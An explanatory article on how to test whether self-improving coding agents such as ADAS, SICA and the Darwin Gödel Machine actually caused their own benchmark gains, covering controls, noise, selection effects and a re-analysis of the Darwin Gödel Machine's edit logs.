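# Controls that test whether a self-improving agent caused its own gains

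## What a self-improving agent changes and what else could explain its gains

A self-improving agent is an AI system that rewrites part of its own software, tests the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the versions that score well. In the last few years, researchers have built many of these agents on large language models, and some report large gains. One coding agent went from solving 17% of its test problems to 53%. The cause of such a gain is harder to establish than its size. The agent may have become better at improving itself, but there are other possible explanations. A stronger model may have written the changes, people may have supplied the useful ideas in advance, or the researchers may have tried so many versions that one was bound to score well by chance.

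Self-improving agents usually rewrite their harness, the program around the language model, and leave the model itself unchanged. A language model only takes in text and puts out text, so to do anything else it needs a program that sends it a prompt, carries out the action it picks (such as opening a file or running a command), feeds back the result, and repeats. The harness is this program along with its prompts, tools and memory. Some papers call it a "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight parts: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, a sandbox that limits what the agent's code can touch, permissions, checks on the output, and the machinery for retries and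 timeouts.

The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can stay the same while all this changes. A model's output depends on what it reads, and its success depends on what the program does with that output. A model that has to write out a whole file to change one line is slow. With a tool that replaces a range of lines, the same model gets more done before the time limit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that editing the harness is also typically faster than retraining and easier to undo.

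A crude harness leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a good part of any difference between two competent ones may be noise. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another, though the gap is only five tasks and the test did not match the computation the two harnesses used. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same combination.

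### A fixed editor, and an agent that edits itself

The task agent is the agent whose benchmark score counts. The editor, which many papers call the meta-agent, is whatever writes changes to the task agent. The two can be separate, as they were in the influential early system from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), usually called ADAS. It used GPT-4 to design agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

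Its archive holds the agents so far and their scores, and starts out with well-known human designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate an answer. In each round, the editor reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, writes it as a single Python function, and goes over the draft twice to check that it is new. The new agent then answers a set of validation questions. If it crashes, the editor can try up to five times to repair it. The agent and its score go into the archive, whether the score is good or bad. After 30 rounds, Hu and colleagues measured the results on separate test questions. The discovered agent scored 79.4 in reading comprehension, against 65.8 for the best human design, and 53.4% in mathematics, against 39.0%. The gains on general knowledge and graduate-level science were three to four points, about the size of the margin of error.

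The editor, GPT-4, did not change between rounds 1 and 30, and Hu and colleagues left improving it to future work.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, took that step in April 2025. Their system, SICA, has no separate editor. After each round, the best version so far becomes the one that edits, and the code it edits is its own. The hope is that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. The models stayed fixed throughout: Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work, with OpenAI's o3-mini available as a "reasoning" helper. "Best" meant the highest value of a formula that Robeyns and colleagues wrote,

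$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\,\bigl(1-\min(1, c/10)\bigr) + 0.25\,\bigl(1-\min(1, t/300)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the score on a task between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. At 300 seconds the system stopped the agent and halved its $U$.

One of the four benchmarks was a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair problems. The seed agent, the human-written version that starts the run, solved 17%. The next fifteen versions scored 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51%. The paper's summary gives the best version's score of 53% rather than the final version's 51%. Robeyns and colleagues report a single run, which cost about $7,000.

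### What else could raise the score

Both systems improved their benchmark scores. At least six things could have caused the gains, and most of them don't involve an agent learning to improve itself.

In ADAS the obvious candidate is the stronger helper. On ARC, a set of grid puzzles, one and the same human-designed agent scored 6.7% with GPT-3.5 and 23.0% with GPT-4. GPT-4 plainly had a good deal to pass on, and prompts and code are a way to pass it on. Yet the discovered designs also helped GPT-4 itself, which scored 30% to 37% with them, and there the editor was no stronger than the model it was designing for. That counts against the helper as the whole story, with the reservation that Hu and colleagues had picked these designs by their test accuracy on ARC. SICA carried its helper inside the agent. In a second experiment, on mathematics and science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87%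 and 79% while the whole seed agent averaged 76%, so an edit that did nothing but hand every question to o3-mini would have counted as self-improvement. (That run gained little in any case.)

People also did much of the designing. Hu and colleagues supplied the starting agents, the framework and the editor's instructions. SICA's seed agent came with file and shell tools, three sub-agents, a tool for analysing the archive, and a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. People set the goal too. Under the formula above, an agent that gave up instantly at no cost would score 0.5 on every task, the same as one that solved the task but spent ten dollars and just under five minutes on it. Robeyns and colleagues say that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Some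 of the rise from 17% therefore came from overcoming a limit that people had set.

A third possible explanation is more computation per task. An agent can often do better simply by asking its model ten times and taking a vote. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the ADAS search and found that the designed agents cost more per question than the human designs they started from. This explanation looks weak for SICA. Between the seed agent and the version that scored 53%, the average cost per problem rose from $1.91 to $2.20, while the average time fell from 130 to 117 seconds. The last version, which scored 51%, was cheaper and faster than the seed. (These averages cover all four benchmarks, not just the repair tasks.) But the search itself cost $7,000, and nobody gave the seed agent a comparable budget for extra attempts.

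Selecting on noisy scores can produce an apparent gain even when no edit helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a loop in which every version is equally good and the scores differ only by chance. The loop keeps a version whenever it beats the best score so far. The first edit has a one in two chance of being kept, the second one in three, and so on, because each new version is as likely as any earlier one to have the highest score. After 99 useless edits, the loop has accepted about four. If the noise follows a bell curve, the apparent gain is about 2.5 standard deviations, but the expected gain on fresh tasks is zero.

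The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have raised SICA's best score. If an agent's true success rate is 17%, its score on 50 independent tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best score among 16 equally good versions would then average around 26%, about 9 points too high. SICA reached 53%, and six of its last seven versions scored 44% or more, so luck cannot be the main explanation. But luck could easily explain the difference between the 53% version and the 47% version from five rounds earlier. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

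Tuning to the test tasks is a separate problem, because it can produce a real gain that does not carry over to new tasks. SICA chose its versions by their scores on the same 50 repair tasks used for its headline figure. Hu and colleagues kept separate test questions, and El and colleagues' repetition shows why that matters. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the agents that did best during the search scored 8 to 11 points lower on new questions, though they lost nothing on the reading benchmark. The two sets of MMLU questions may differ somewhat in difficulty, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

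The remaining explanation is that the editor improved, which is what makes self-improvement interesting. This can happen in SICA but not in ADAS, whose design keeps the editor fixed, and ADAS still gained 14 points in mathematics. So even a steadily rising score is no evidence that the editor improved.

### Two claims, and runs that differ in one ingredient

Chen and colleagues distinguish product claims, that the final agent is better, from process claims, that the agent became better at making improvements. Either can be true without the other. Comparing the final agent with the seed agent on new tasks under the same budget is enough to test a product claim. Testing a process claim requires controlled comparisons of the improvement procedure itself, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also argues.

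A control here is a second run or test that differs from the first in one ingredient. Hu and colleagues had described their editor as building on its own discoveries, with ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 combined in the best ARC agent. El and colleagues ran a small control that changed only what the editor could read. In one condition it saw every earlier design, as in ADAS. In another it saw only the seven starting agents, so no design could build on a previous one. The second condition averaged 55.9 on the tests, against 52.2 for the first, and both beat the best starting agent, which scored 49.0. The second condition's lead may not be real, because each condition had only three runs and nearly three quarters of the gap comes from one mathematics benchmark. Still, the gain evidently did not require accumulated discoveries, since sampling many designs and keeping the best was enough to produce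 it.

The table gives the controls that bear on the six explanations.

| Control | What differs | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-editor control | In one run new agents take over the editing; in the other the seed agent makes every edit. | The model, the human prompts and selection as reasons for the difference, since both runs have them. |
| Change of editor model | The loop runs with a stronger or weaker model as editor, or with the task agent's own model. | A stronger helper. |
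| Swap test | An early editor and a late one improve the same starting agent on the same budget. | A starting agent that had become easier to improve. |
| Random-edit control | One run draws its edits without a model; testing and selection stay the same. | Selection on noisy scores. |
| No-op edit | An agent runs before and after a change that should not affect its behaviour. | Noise: any difference in score gives its size. |
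| Compute-matched control | The seed agent gets as much computation as the improved agent, or the whole search, used. | More computation. |
| Human-designed comparison | People build an agent with the same effort. | A seed agent so weak that any competent redesign would beat it. |
| Knockout | The finished agent runs with and without one discovered component. | Credit for components that do nothing. |
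| Held-out tasks | The agents face tasks that neither the edits nor the selection used. | Tuning to the test tasks. |
| Rerun of the loop | The whole loop starts again from the same seed agent. | One lucky run. |

The fixed-editor control, which was used to test the coding agent Darwin Gödel Machine, measures whether letting the editor change improves results over a whole run. The swap test measures whether the late editor is better than the early one. The fixed-editor control can't show this, because its two runs soon hold different task agents and their editors are no longer working on the same thing. Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents that both score zero, where any editor would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early editor worked on the first and a late editor on the second, the late one would look better by 0.7 even though the editors are equally good.

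### How many studies run such controls

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. They excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory and papers without a working loop, which left 114 studies. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving, and the main counts cover those 90.

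| Reported in the study | Studies out of 90 |
| --- | --- |
| Tests on tasks independent of all selection | 54 |
| A comparison at a matched budget | 33 |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, with the results of each tested outside the loop's own selection | 20 |
| A null control, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance of edits | 17 |

For 66 of the 90 systems, the researchers report a single run of the loop or don't say how many they did, no doubt partly because reruns are expensive. So for most of these systems, nobody outside the team can tell whether a second run would have produced any gain.

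The counts are less certain than they look. An AI assistant did the first round of coding from the full texts. A human coder then coded a random 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. Chen and colleagues corrected the codes for those studies and tightened the rules for the others, but no person checked most of the remaining codes one by one. Among the self-described self-improvers, independent test tasks are rarer in the human-checked sample than in the full count (45% against 60%), and so are tested reruns (14% against 22%). Null controls are more common in the checked sample, appearing in 28% of all the checked studies and 15% of the unchecked ones. The figure of 17 is therefore probably too low and 54 too high. The search also caught only papers that use the phrase. For comparison, Chen and colleagues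 coded 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside the search, and found null controls in a fifth and tested reruns in a quarter.

The evidence is weaker for the process claim, which is that the improvement procedure itself got better. Researchers make this claim in 26 of the 90 studies, and 23 of those include some comparison that bears on it. Only four ran an earlier and a later editor from the same starting point on a matched budget.

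## The Darwin Gödel Machine: freezing the agent that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, came out in May 2025, a month after SICA. All three researchers who wrote ADAS worked on it, and this time they let the agent that makes the edits change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. They also ran the loop with the seed agent making every edit, and that run reached 39.0%. The 11-point difference between the two runs is their main evidence that self-editing helped.

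The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can prove that a change will improve an agent built on a language model, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. "Darwin" refers to the archive of agent versions, in which even mediocre versions can be used to produce new ones.

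### One round of the loop

The seed agent is deliberately basic, with one tool for running shell commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files. Its language model stays fixed throughout. Each round produces one new agent.

A round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent with score $s$ (between 0 and 1) and $n$ working children has a chance proportional to

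$$\frac{\sigma\bigl(10(s-0.5)\bigr)}{1+n}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A childless agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become the next parent as a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the higher-scoring agent has nine working children, that advantage is gone. No agent's chance ever falls to zero, so the search can return to an agent that once looked unpromising. The best SWE-bench agent has two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

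The next step chooses what the edit should address. On Polyglot, the second benchmark, which consists of programming exercises in six languages, this is always a randomly drawn task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, it can also be a goal that the designers wrote. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) describes how the choice is made. If at least 10% of the parent's attempts ended in an empty patch, meaning no code change, there is a one in four chance that the goal is "solve empty patches". If that goal isn't chosen, there is a one in four chance of "solve stochasticity", which concerns results that vary between attempts. If neither goal is chosen and the parent exceeded the amount of text its model can read, there is a one in four chance of "solve context length". Otherwise, the edit addresses a failed task.

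When the parent agent fails a task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 diagnoses the failure. It reads the parent's log of the attempt and the tests that decide whether a solution counts, which are hidden from the task agent. It then proposes a general improvement to the agent, written like a feature request to a software engineer. The parent implements this request in its own code without seeing the failed attempt.

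The new agent is then tested in stages, because running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The first ten tasks show whether it can still edit code, and the next 50 give an estimate of how good it is. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the top two of the archive, it takes another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve over 40% of the first ten tasks to take the other 50.

The system archives any agent that runs and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score, and discards the rest. The DGM's human designers set the sampling formula, the tests and the admission rule, and the DGM can't change them.

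### The one line that differs

In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, $p$ is the parent, $c$ the child and $g_0$ the seed agent. The full system and the fixed-editor control differ in a single line:

$$\text{full system: } c \leftarrow p.\mathrm{modify}(p) \qquad\quad \text{fixed editor: } c \leftarrow g_0.\mathrm{modify}(p)$$

The task agents still evolve in the control. A good descendant can become a parent, and its children can build on its code. But the seed agent does all the editing, with the tools it had at the start. Suppose an early edit adds a tool that replaces a few lines of a file. In the full system, agents that inherit the tool can use it whenever they edit their own code. In the control, they can use it only on benchmark tasks, and the seed agent still edits by overwriting whole files.

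The control is narrower than Zhang and colleagues' label for it, "without self-improvement", suggests. o1 diagnoses the failures in both runs, so the runs differ only in which agent implements the proposed change. A gap between them could show that descendants are better at implementing a proposal, but not that they have better ideas about what to change. Implementation does seem to matter a good deal. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, point to two DGM agents that both came out of attempts at finer-grained file editing. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%, although differences between their parents may account for some of that.

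Zhang and colleagues also ran two variants in which agents still edit themselves but the parent is chosen differently. One variant keeps no archive and always edits the latest working version. The other chooses the parent with the best score instead of sampling.

| Run | Who edits | Choice of parent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed agent, before any edits | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
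| Full system | the parent | sampled from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | the seed agent | sampled from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy parent choice | the parent | best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the parent | latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and the version with a fixed editor gained 19 (63% of that). On Polyglot, the full system gained 24 points and the fixed-editor version gained 14 (58%). On both benchmarks, runs in which the editor never improved still achieved more than half of the full system's gain.

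The gains can't be divided into separate shares, with the other 11 and 10 points credited to self-editing. Removing the archive lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 points and freezing the editor lowered it by 11, which adds up to 38 points from a total gain of 30. If these differences are real, the effects of the archive and self-editing must depend on each other. One likely reason is that a run with no archive can't return to an earlier version after a bad edit, so a better editor has little to work with. Zhang and colleagues did not run the remaining combination, a fixed editor with no archive, which would have shown how much self-editing adds on its own.

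In the greedy variant, agents edited themselves for the whole run but finished within a point of the fixed editor on SWE-bench and within one task of it on Polyglot. On these figures, changing how the system picks parents lowered scores about as much as freezing the editor did.

### Help that both runs received

Both runs had a lot of outside help, most obviously from o1, which was a stronger reasoner than the models it advised and had access to the tests. A proposal from o1 could in principle have included the answer to a particular task. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to keep its proposals general, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they checked the logs and edits by hand.

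People also supplied the prompts, some of which are very specific. For Polyglot, the instructions to o1 include the correct nesting level for certain fields in a tool's description, which can break the tool if it's wrong. They also suggest looking for improvements in the agent's tools or its main workflow.

At least a quarter of the edits in the SWE-bench runs should start from a designer's goal, because "solve stochasticity" is open to every parent. For a parent with all three problems, the figure is $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%. The best SWE-bench agent ended up with features that fit these goals closely. It tries again when a patch is empty, summarises the conversation when the text gets too long, and writes up to three solutions and picks the best. The seed agent's main file already imported a function for breaking ties between candidate solutions, which gave the last feature a head start. None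 of this proves that the goals prompted those edits, since o1 could have reached the same ideas from failed tasks.

On Polyglot, the agent also gets help from a second model. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit its own code and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. On SWE-bench, Claude does both jobs. Zhang and colleagues chose it for that benchmark because it was the stronger coder in preliminary tests. The Polyglot agent therefore edits its code with a better model than the one that takes the test, much as in ADAS.

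The fixed-editor control accounts for all of this help at once, because the seed agent's run used the same o1 model, prompts, rules for assigning goals and pairing of models. If this help fully explained the gains, the two runs should have reached about the same score.

The help can still be necessary for the difference. Imagine that o1's proposals were worthless. A skilled editor and a clumsy one would then both spend 80 rounds building useless features, both runs would stay near 20%, and the gap would vanish even though one editor really was better. To put this in symbols, let $Y(e,h)$ be the final score, where $e$ is 1 if the editor can change and 0 if it can't, and $h$ is 1 if the outside help is there and 0 if it isn't. The experiment measured

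$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,1) = 50 - 39 = 11 \text{ points}$$

The gain from an agent improving itself unaided would correspond to $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$, which the experiment doesn't determine because every run in the table kept o1. It could be zero, or it could be more than 11 if clear instructions from o1 were making up for the seed agent's weakness as an editor. Measuring it would take another pair of runs in which the agent that edits also diagnoses the failures.

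Also, only the rules for the help were the same in both runs. Once the runs produced different agents, o1 read different logs, and different parents qualified for the designers' goals. These differences follow from the one changed line, so they aren't a flaw in the control. But the 11 points reflect all the effects of that change, and better edits are only one possible effect.

### One run each, at different prices

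Zhang and colleagues ran each SWE-bench version once. The 11-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points if both of the best agents took all 200 tasks, and about 7 if the fixed editor's best agent took only the first 60. These rough estimates ignore the overlap in tasks and account only for chance in which tasks were in the test. A second run from the same seed agent would draw different parents and different failures, and could reach a very different score. One run per version isn't enough to estimate how much scores vary between runs.

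The 10-point gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50, with a standard error of about 9 points, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores on 50 tasks come in steps of 2 points, and those figures fit results of 38%, 42% and 42%, so the published run was apparently the worst of the three. The fixed editor's 28% is well below all of them. If fixed-editor runs vary as little as the full system's, a score this far from the full system's mean would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

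The Darwin Gödel Machine paper repeats only the full-system run on Polyglot, so the variation between fixed-editor runs is unknown. It may well be larger than the full system's, because a fixed-editor run produces fewer working agents. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, against $350 on SWE-bench. Even including the cost of the edits, two more fixed-editor runs would have cost little compared with the SWE-bench experiments.

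The Polyglot comparison also uses the tasks on which the loop measured its agents. The full system's best agent scored 38.0% on those 50 tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The seed agent scored about the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so some of the gain on the 50 tasks was evidently luck or tuning. Zhang and colleagues don't give a whole-benchmark score for the fixed editor's best agent, so it's unclear whether the 10-point gap between the two agents would shrink as well.

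The finished agent did improve on the seed agent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used in its evolution, which is double the seed agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the seed agent with the same model solved 19.0%. But these tests measure only the finished agent, which would have scored just as well if a fixed editor had written the same code.

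The two runs also differed in cost. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the fixed-editor run cost about $10,000, as did the run with no archive. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of attempts by giving all three runs 80 rounds, but they did not control for spending.

Testing probably accounts for a good part of the extra $12,000. In the full system, 51.3% of the edits produced a working agent, compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor. Over 80 attempts, that is 41 working agents compared with 26, and testing the 15 additional agents on 60 tasks each would cost a little over $5,000. The full system also had more agents strong enough for the 140 extra tasks, which cost about $800 per agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents also tend to cost more to run.

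Some of the money spent may have gone into extra attempts at the edits themselves. One change in the best agent's lineage gives the agent up to three tries if a patch is empty or touches only test files. The same program solves benchmark tasks and edits the agent, so a descendant with this change also gets up to three tries at each self-edit, while the seed agent gets one. It's fair to call that descendant a better editor, but it also uses more computation. The seed agent might also have produced more working children if someone had rerun it after every empty patch.

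Zhang and colleagues defend the cost gap by arguing that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates and may never match it. They add that Polyglot runs are far cheaper, that training large language models was also very expensive at first, that human engineers cost money too, and that computing prices are falling.

Most of this argues that the DGM is worth its price, not that the comparison was fair. Only the point about stagnation bears on the control, and it assumes that a longer fixed-editor run would have brought no further gains. The fixed editor's gains came early and then tapered off, which gives that assumption some support. But at that run's rate of spending, $22,000 would have paid for about 176 rounds, 96 more than it ran, and nobody knows what those would have brought. The reverse check would have needed no new run. Zhang and colleagues could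 have reported the full system's best score when it had spent $10,000, which would have been around round 36 if the spending was even and later if costs rose as the agents grew stronger.

### What people have concluded from the control

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's announcement, makes the strongest claims. It says that the control without self-improvement "performs far worse", and that the experiments validate the idea that self-editing speeds up the system's learning. "Far worse" overstates the gap, since the control nearly doubled the seed agent's score on SWE-bench and doubled it on Polyglot. The announcement also treats better coding scores as evidence that the agent has become better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues are more careful and call this a key assumption. It's a reasonable one, and SICA relied on it too, but a benchmark score can also rise through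 changes that don't make the agent better at editing itself, such as writing three solutions to each task and picking one.

Li and colleagues (June 2026) use the control to rule out the possibility that the full result came only from a fixed editor producing one agent after another. They argue that if it had, the fixed-editor run would have been competitive with the full system, and it was not. They make a similar argument about the archive, based on the greedy and no-archive runs. They worked from the published scores and did not rerun any experiments.

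The argument depends on the word "only". It refutes the claim that a fixed editor accounts for all 30 points, provided that the gap would survive more runs. It doesn't refute the more modest view that a fixed editor, with o1's diagnoses and an archive to select from, accounts for most of them. It also doesn't show how the remaining 11 points arose. The full system had 41 working agents to choose from instead of 26, so it would probably have found a higher best score even if its average edit was no better. Li and colleagues mention the difference in working agents, but they treat it as a sign that the system preserves its ability to modify itself and don't consider it as a source of the score gap.

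Li and colleagues' account of who did what also needs correcting. They list the human contributions as the seed agent, its tools, the archive and sampling rules, the tests and the safety measures, and they credit the parent agents with reading the logs and proposing changes. The main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper also describes the parents as doing this, but in the experiments o1 read the logs and proposed the changes in both runs. The control therefore tested only the implementation, not the rest of the work that Li and colleagues credit to the parents.

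The final scores can't show whether descendants wrote better edits or just more edits that worked, but the individual edits might. The project's code repository, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the model logs from the experiments, and Rong He has since used them to compare the edits one by one.

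## Re-analysing the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs: better edits or better selection

If o1's diagnosis of a failed task guides the edit that follows, the edit should fix that task more often than it fixes the parent's other failed tasks. In October 2026, Rong He checked this in the logs of six DGM runs, which covered the full system, the fixed editor and the version with no archive on both benchmarks. Edits fixed the tasks that prompted them no more often than the other failed tasks. Self-editing and the fixed editor differed most clearly in how often an edit produced a working agent.

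### Testing whether a failure guides the edit

The test relies on the DGM choosing each edit's target, the failed task that o1 will diagnose, at random from the tasks the parent failed, unless the edit starts from a designer's goal. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If the choice of target had no influence on the edit, the target has a one in ten chance of being among those four. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of targets expected to be repaired by luck alone. The test doesn't require estimates of how hard the tasks are or how good the child is, because it always compares tasks attempted by the same child. The idea goes back to Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who showed in 1943 that mutations making bacteria resistant to a virus arise independently of exposure to the virus, which then selects the resistant bacteria.

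He calls the quantity directedness. For one edit, let $e$ be the target, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of tasks that the parent failed, and $Y(t)$ the child's result on task $t$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{e\})$$

where the second term is the share of the parent's other failures that the child repaired. The average of $d$ over many edits is zero if the target makes no difference. A separate measure, the net score change, covers everything the edit did to the score:

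$$\Delta = \frac{\text{failures repaired} - \text{correct answers broken}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

An edit can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by fixing its target and breaking ten tasks that used to work.

The logs contain 145 edits that started from a failed task, produced a working child, and have a result for that child on the target.

| Run | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance |
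| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, full system | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full system | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

Overall, the children repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of the other failures. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0.

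Ordinary significance tests assume independent edits, but these edits are dependent because each agent inherits its ancestors' code. He therefore used a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, at each edit, bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the current money that the child will repair the target. The edit multiplies the money by $1+\lambda(y-q)$, where $y$ is 1 if the child repaired the target and 0 if it didn't, and $q$ is the share of all the parent's failures that the child repaired. If being the target doesn't affect whether a failure is repaired, the gambler breaks even on average, whatever happened in earlier edits, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Averaged over 20 values of $\lambda$, the gambler ended with 15 cents.

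The sample was large enough to detect an effect of practical size. If edits had repaired their targets 6 percentage points more often than chance, a simpler version of the test would have detected the difference 72% of the time. It would have detected a 10-point difference 96% of the time. Edits also did not preferentially repair other failures in the target's programming language or code repository.

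The text of the proposals supports the same conclusion. Early in the full SWE-bench run, o1 diagnosed three different failures in two repositories and each time proposed letting the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. By a measure of text similarity, a proposal from that run was closer to the failure it targeted than to another of the parent's failures 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

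### What a lack of directedness leaves open

An edit that helps with every failure equally has no directedness, but it may still be excellent. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose general improvements, and a line-range editing tool is a good example.

He replies that even a general edit should repair its target more often than other failures if it removes the cause of the target's failure, unless all the failures share that cause. In a made-up example, a tenth of an agent's failures come from a clumsy editing tool, another tenth from overlong conversations, and the rest from causes that no change to the harness can fix. A perfect editor always removes the cause of its target's failure if it can, and otherwise removes one of the two fixable causes at random. It repairs 20% of its targets and 10% of other failures, a gap of 10 points. If removing the cause rescues only one in five of the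 affected tasks, the gap shrinks to 2 points, which is the upper end of the interval from the logs. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with an editor that diagnoses well, unless its repairs are rarely enough to rescue the task.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because many failures may be out of reach. About 17% of the failures in the full SWE-bench run visibly stem from the harness, such as an empty patch or a conversation that exceeded the model's limit, though the harness may have caused others without leaving such a trace. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) replayed failed tasks from a range of benchmarks with different instructions, a richer harness or a stronger model. No single change led to success in 59.7% of their comparisons.

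The DGM assigned the designers' goals at random among the parents that qualified, so its logs also contain a small experiment on those goals. Counting all attempts, "solve empty patches" raised the chance of a working child with the intended improvement by 10 percentage points and "solve context length" raised it by 3, but neither effect is statistically significant. The goals look more successful among working children that took at least 50 tasks. Every such child with the empty-patches goal produced fewer empty patches than its parent, and the context goal had similar success. But this count leaves out attempts that produced no such child, and only 18% of attempts at the context goal produced one, compared with 40% of other attempts. Edits with a designer's goal raised the score by an average of 0.34 points and edits based on o1's own diagnosis by 0.33, so there is no sign that the designers'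 goals led to better edits.

### How the best score can rise when the average edit does nothing

On average, a working edit raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1 points in the full system and lowered it by 0.7 points with the fixed editor. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, as large as the difference itself, so the logs don't show that self-editing agents wrote better edits. A typical edit in the full system repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

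Averages this small seem at odds with a best score that climbed from 20% to 50%. The explanation may lie in the spread. Individual edits in the full system changed the score with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Some of that is noise, because each agent took the tests only once. In the run with no archive, the standard deviation was just 3.3 points, and He treats all of it as noise by assuming that those edits had no real effect. The real spread in the full system is then

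$$\sqrt{7.2^2-3.3^2} \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

With a spread like that, one edit in six would raise the agent's score by more than 6 points even if edits had no effect on average. The DGM's formula for choosing parents favours high scorers, so good edits can accumulate along a line of descent while bad ones tend not to be passed on.

He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times to see how much selection could raise scores if the editor never got better at writing edits. The true effects of the simulated edits average zero, and their spread matches the estimate for that run. The effects shrink as an agent's score rises, because there is less room for improvement. The simulation also matches the run's share of edits that yield a working agent and uses the DGM's own rules for choosing parents.

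| SWE-bench run | Mean score change per working edit | Best score, actual run | Best score, median simulated run (middle 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% (37–65%) |
| Fixed editor | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% (31–59%) |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% (23–27%) |

The simulated gains are mostly real, unlike those in the earlier example of 99 useless edits. Many of the simulated edits improve the agent, others harm it, and selection keeps the improvements. The finished agent would also do better on new tasks, so the simulation is evidence only against the inference that the editor must have improved.

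The editor may still be skilled even if the average is zero. Random changes to a program would nearly always make it worse or stop it working, so a model whose edits help about as often as they hurt is doing something difficult.

The simulated full system has a median of 51%, against 44% for the simulated fixed editor. The two simulations differ in how many edits yield a working agent and, slightly, in the spread of the edits' effects (6.4 points against 6.1). Those differences alone produce the 7-point gap between the medians, which is most of the 11-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

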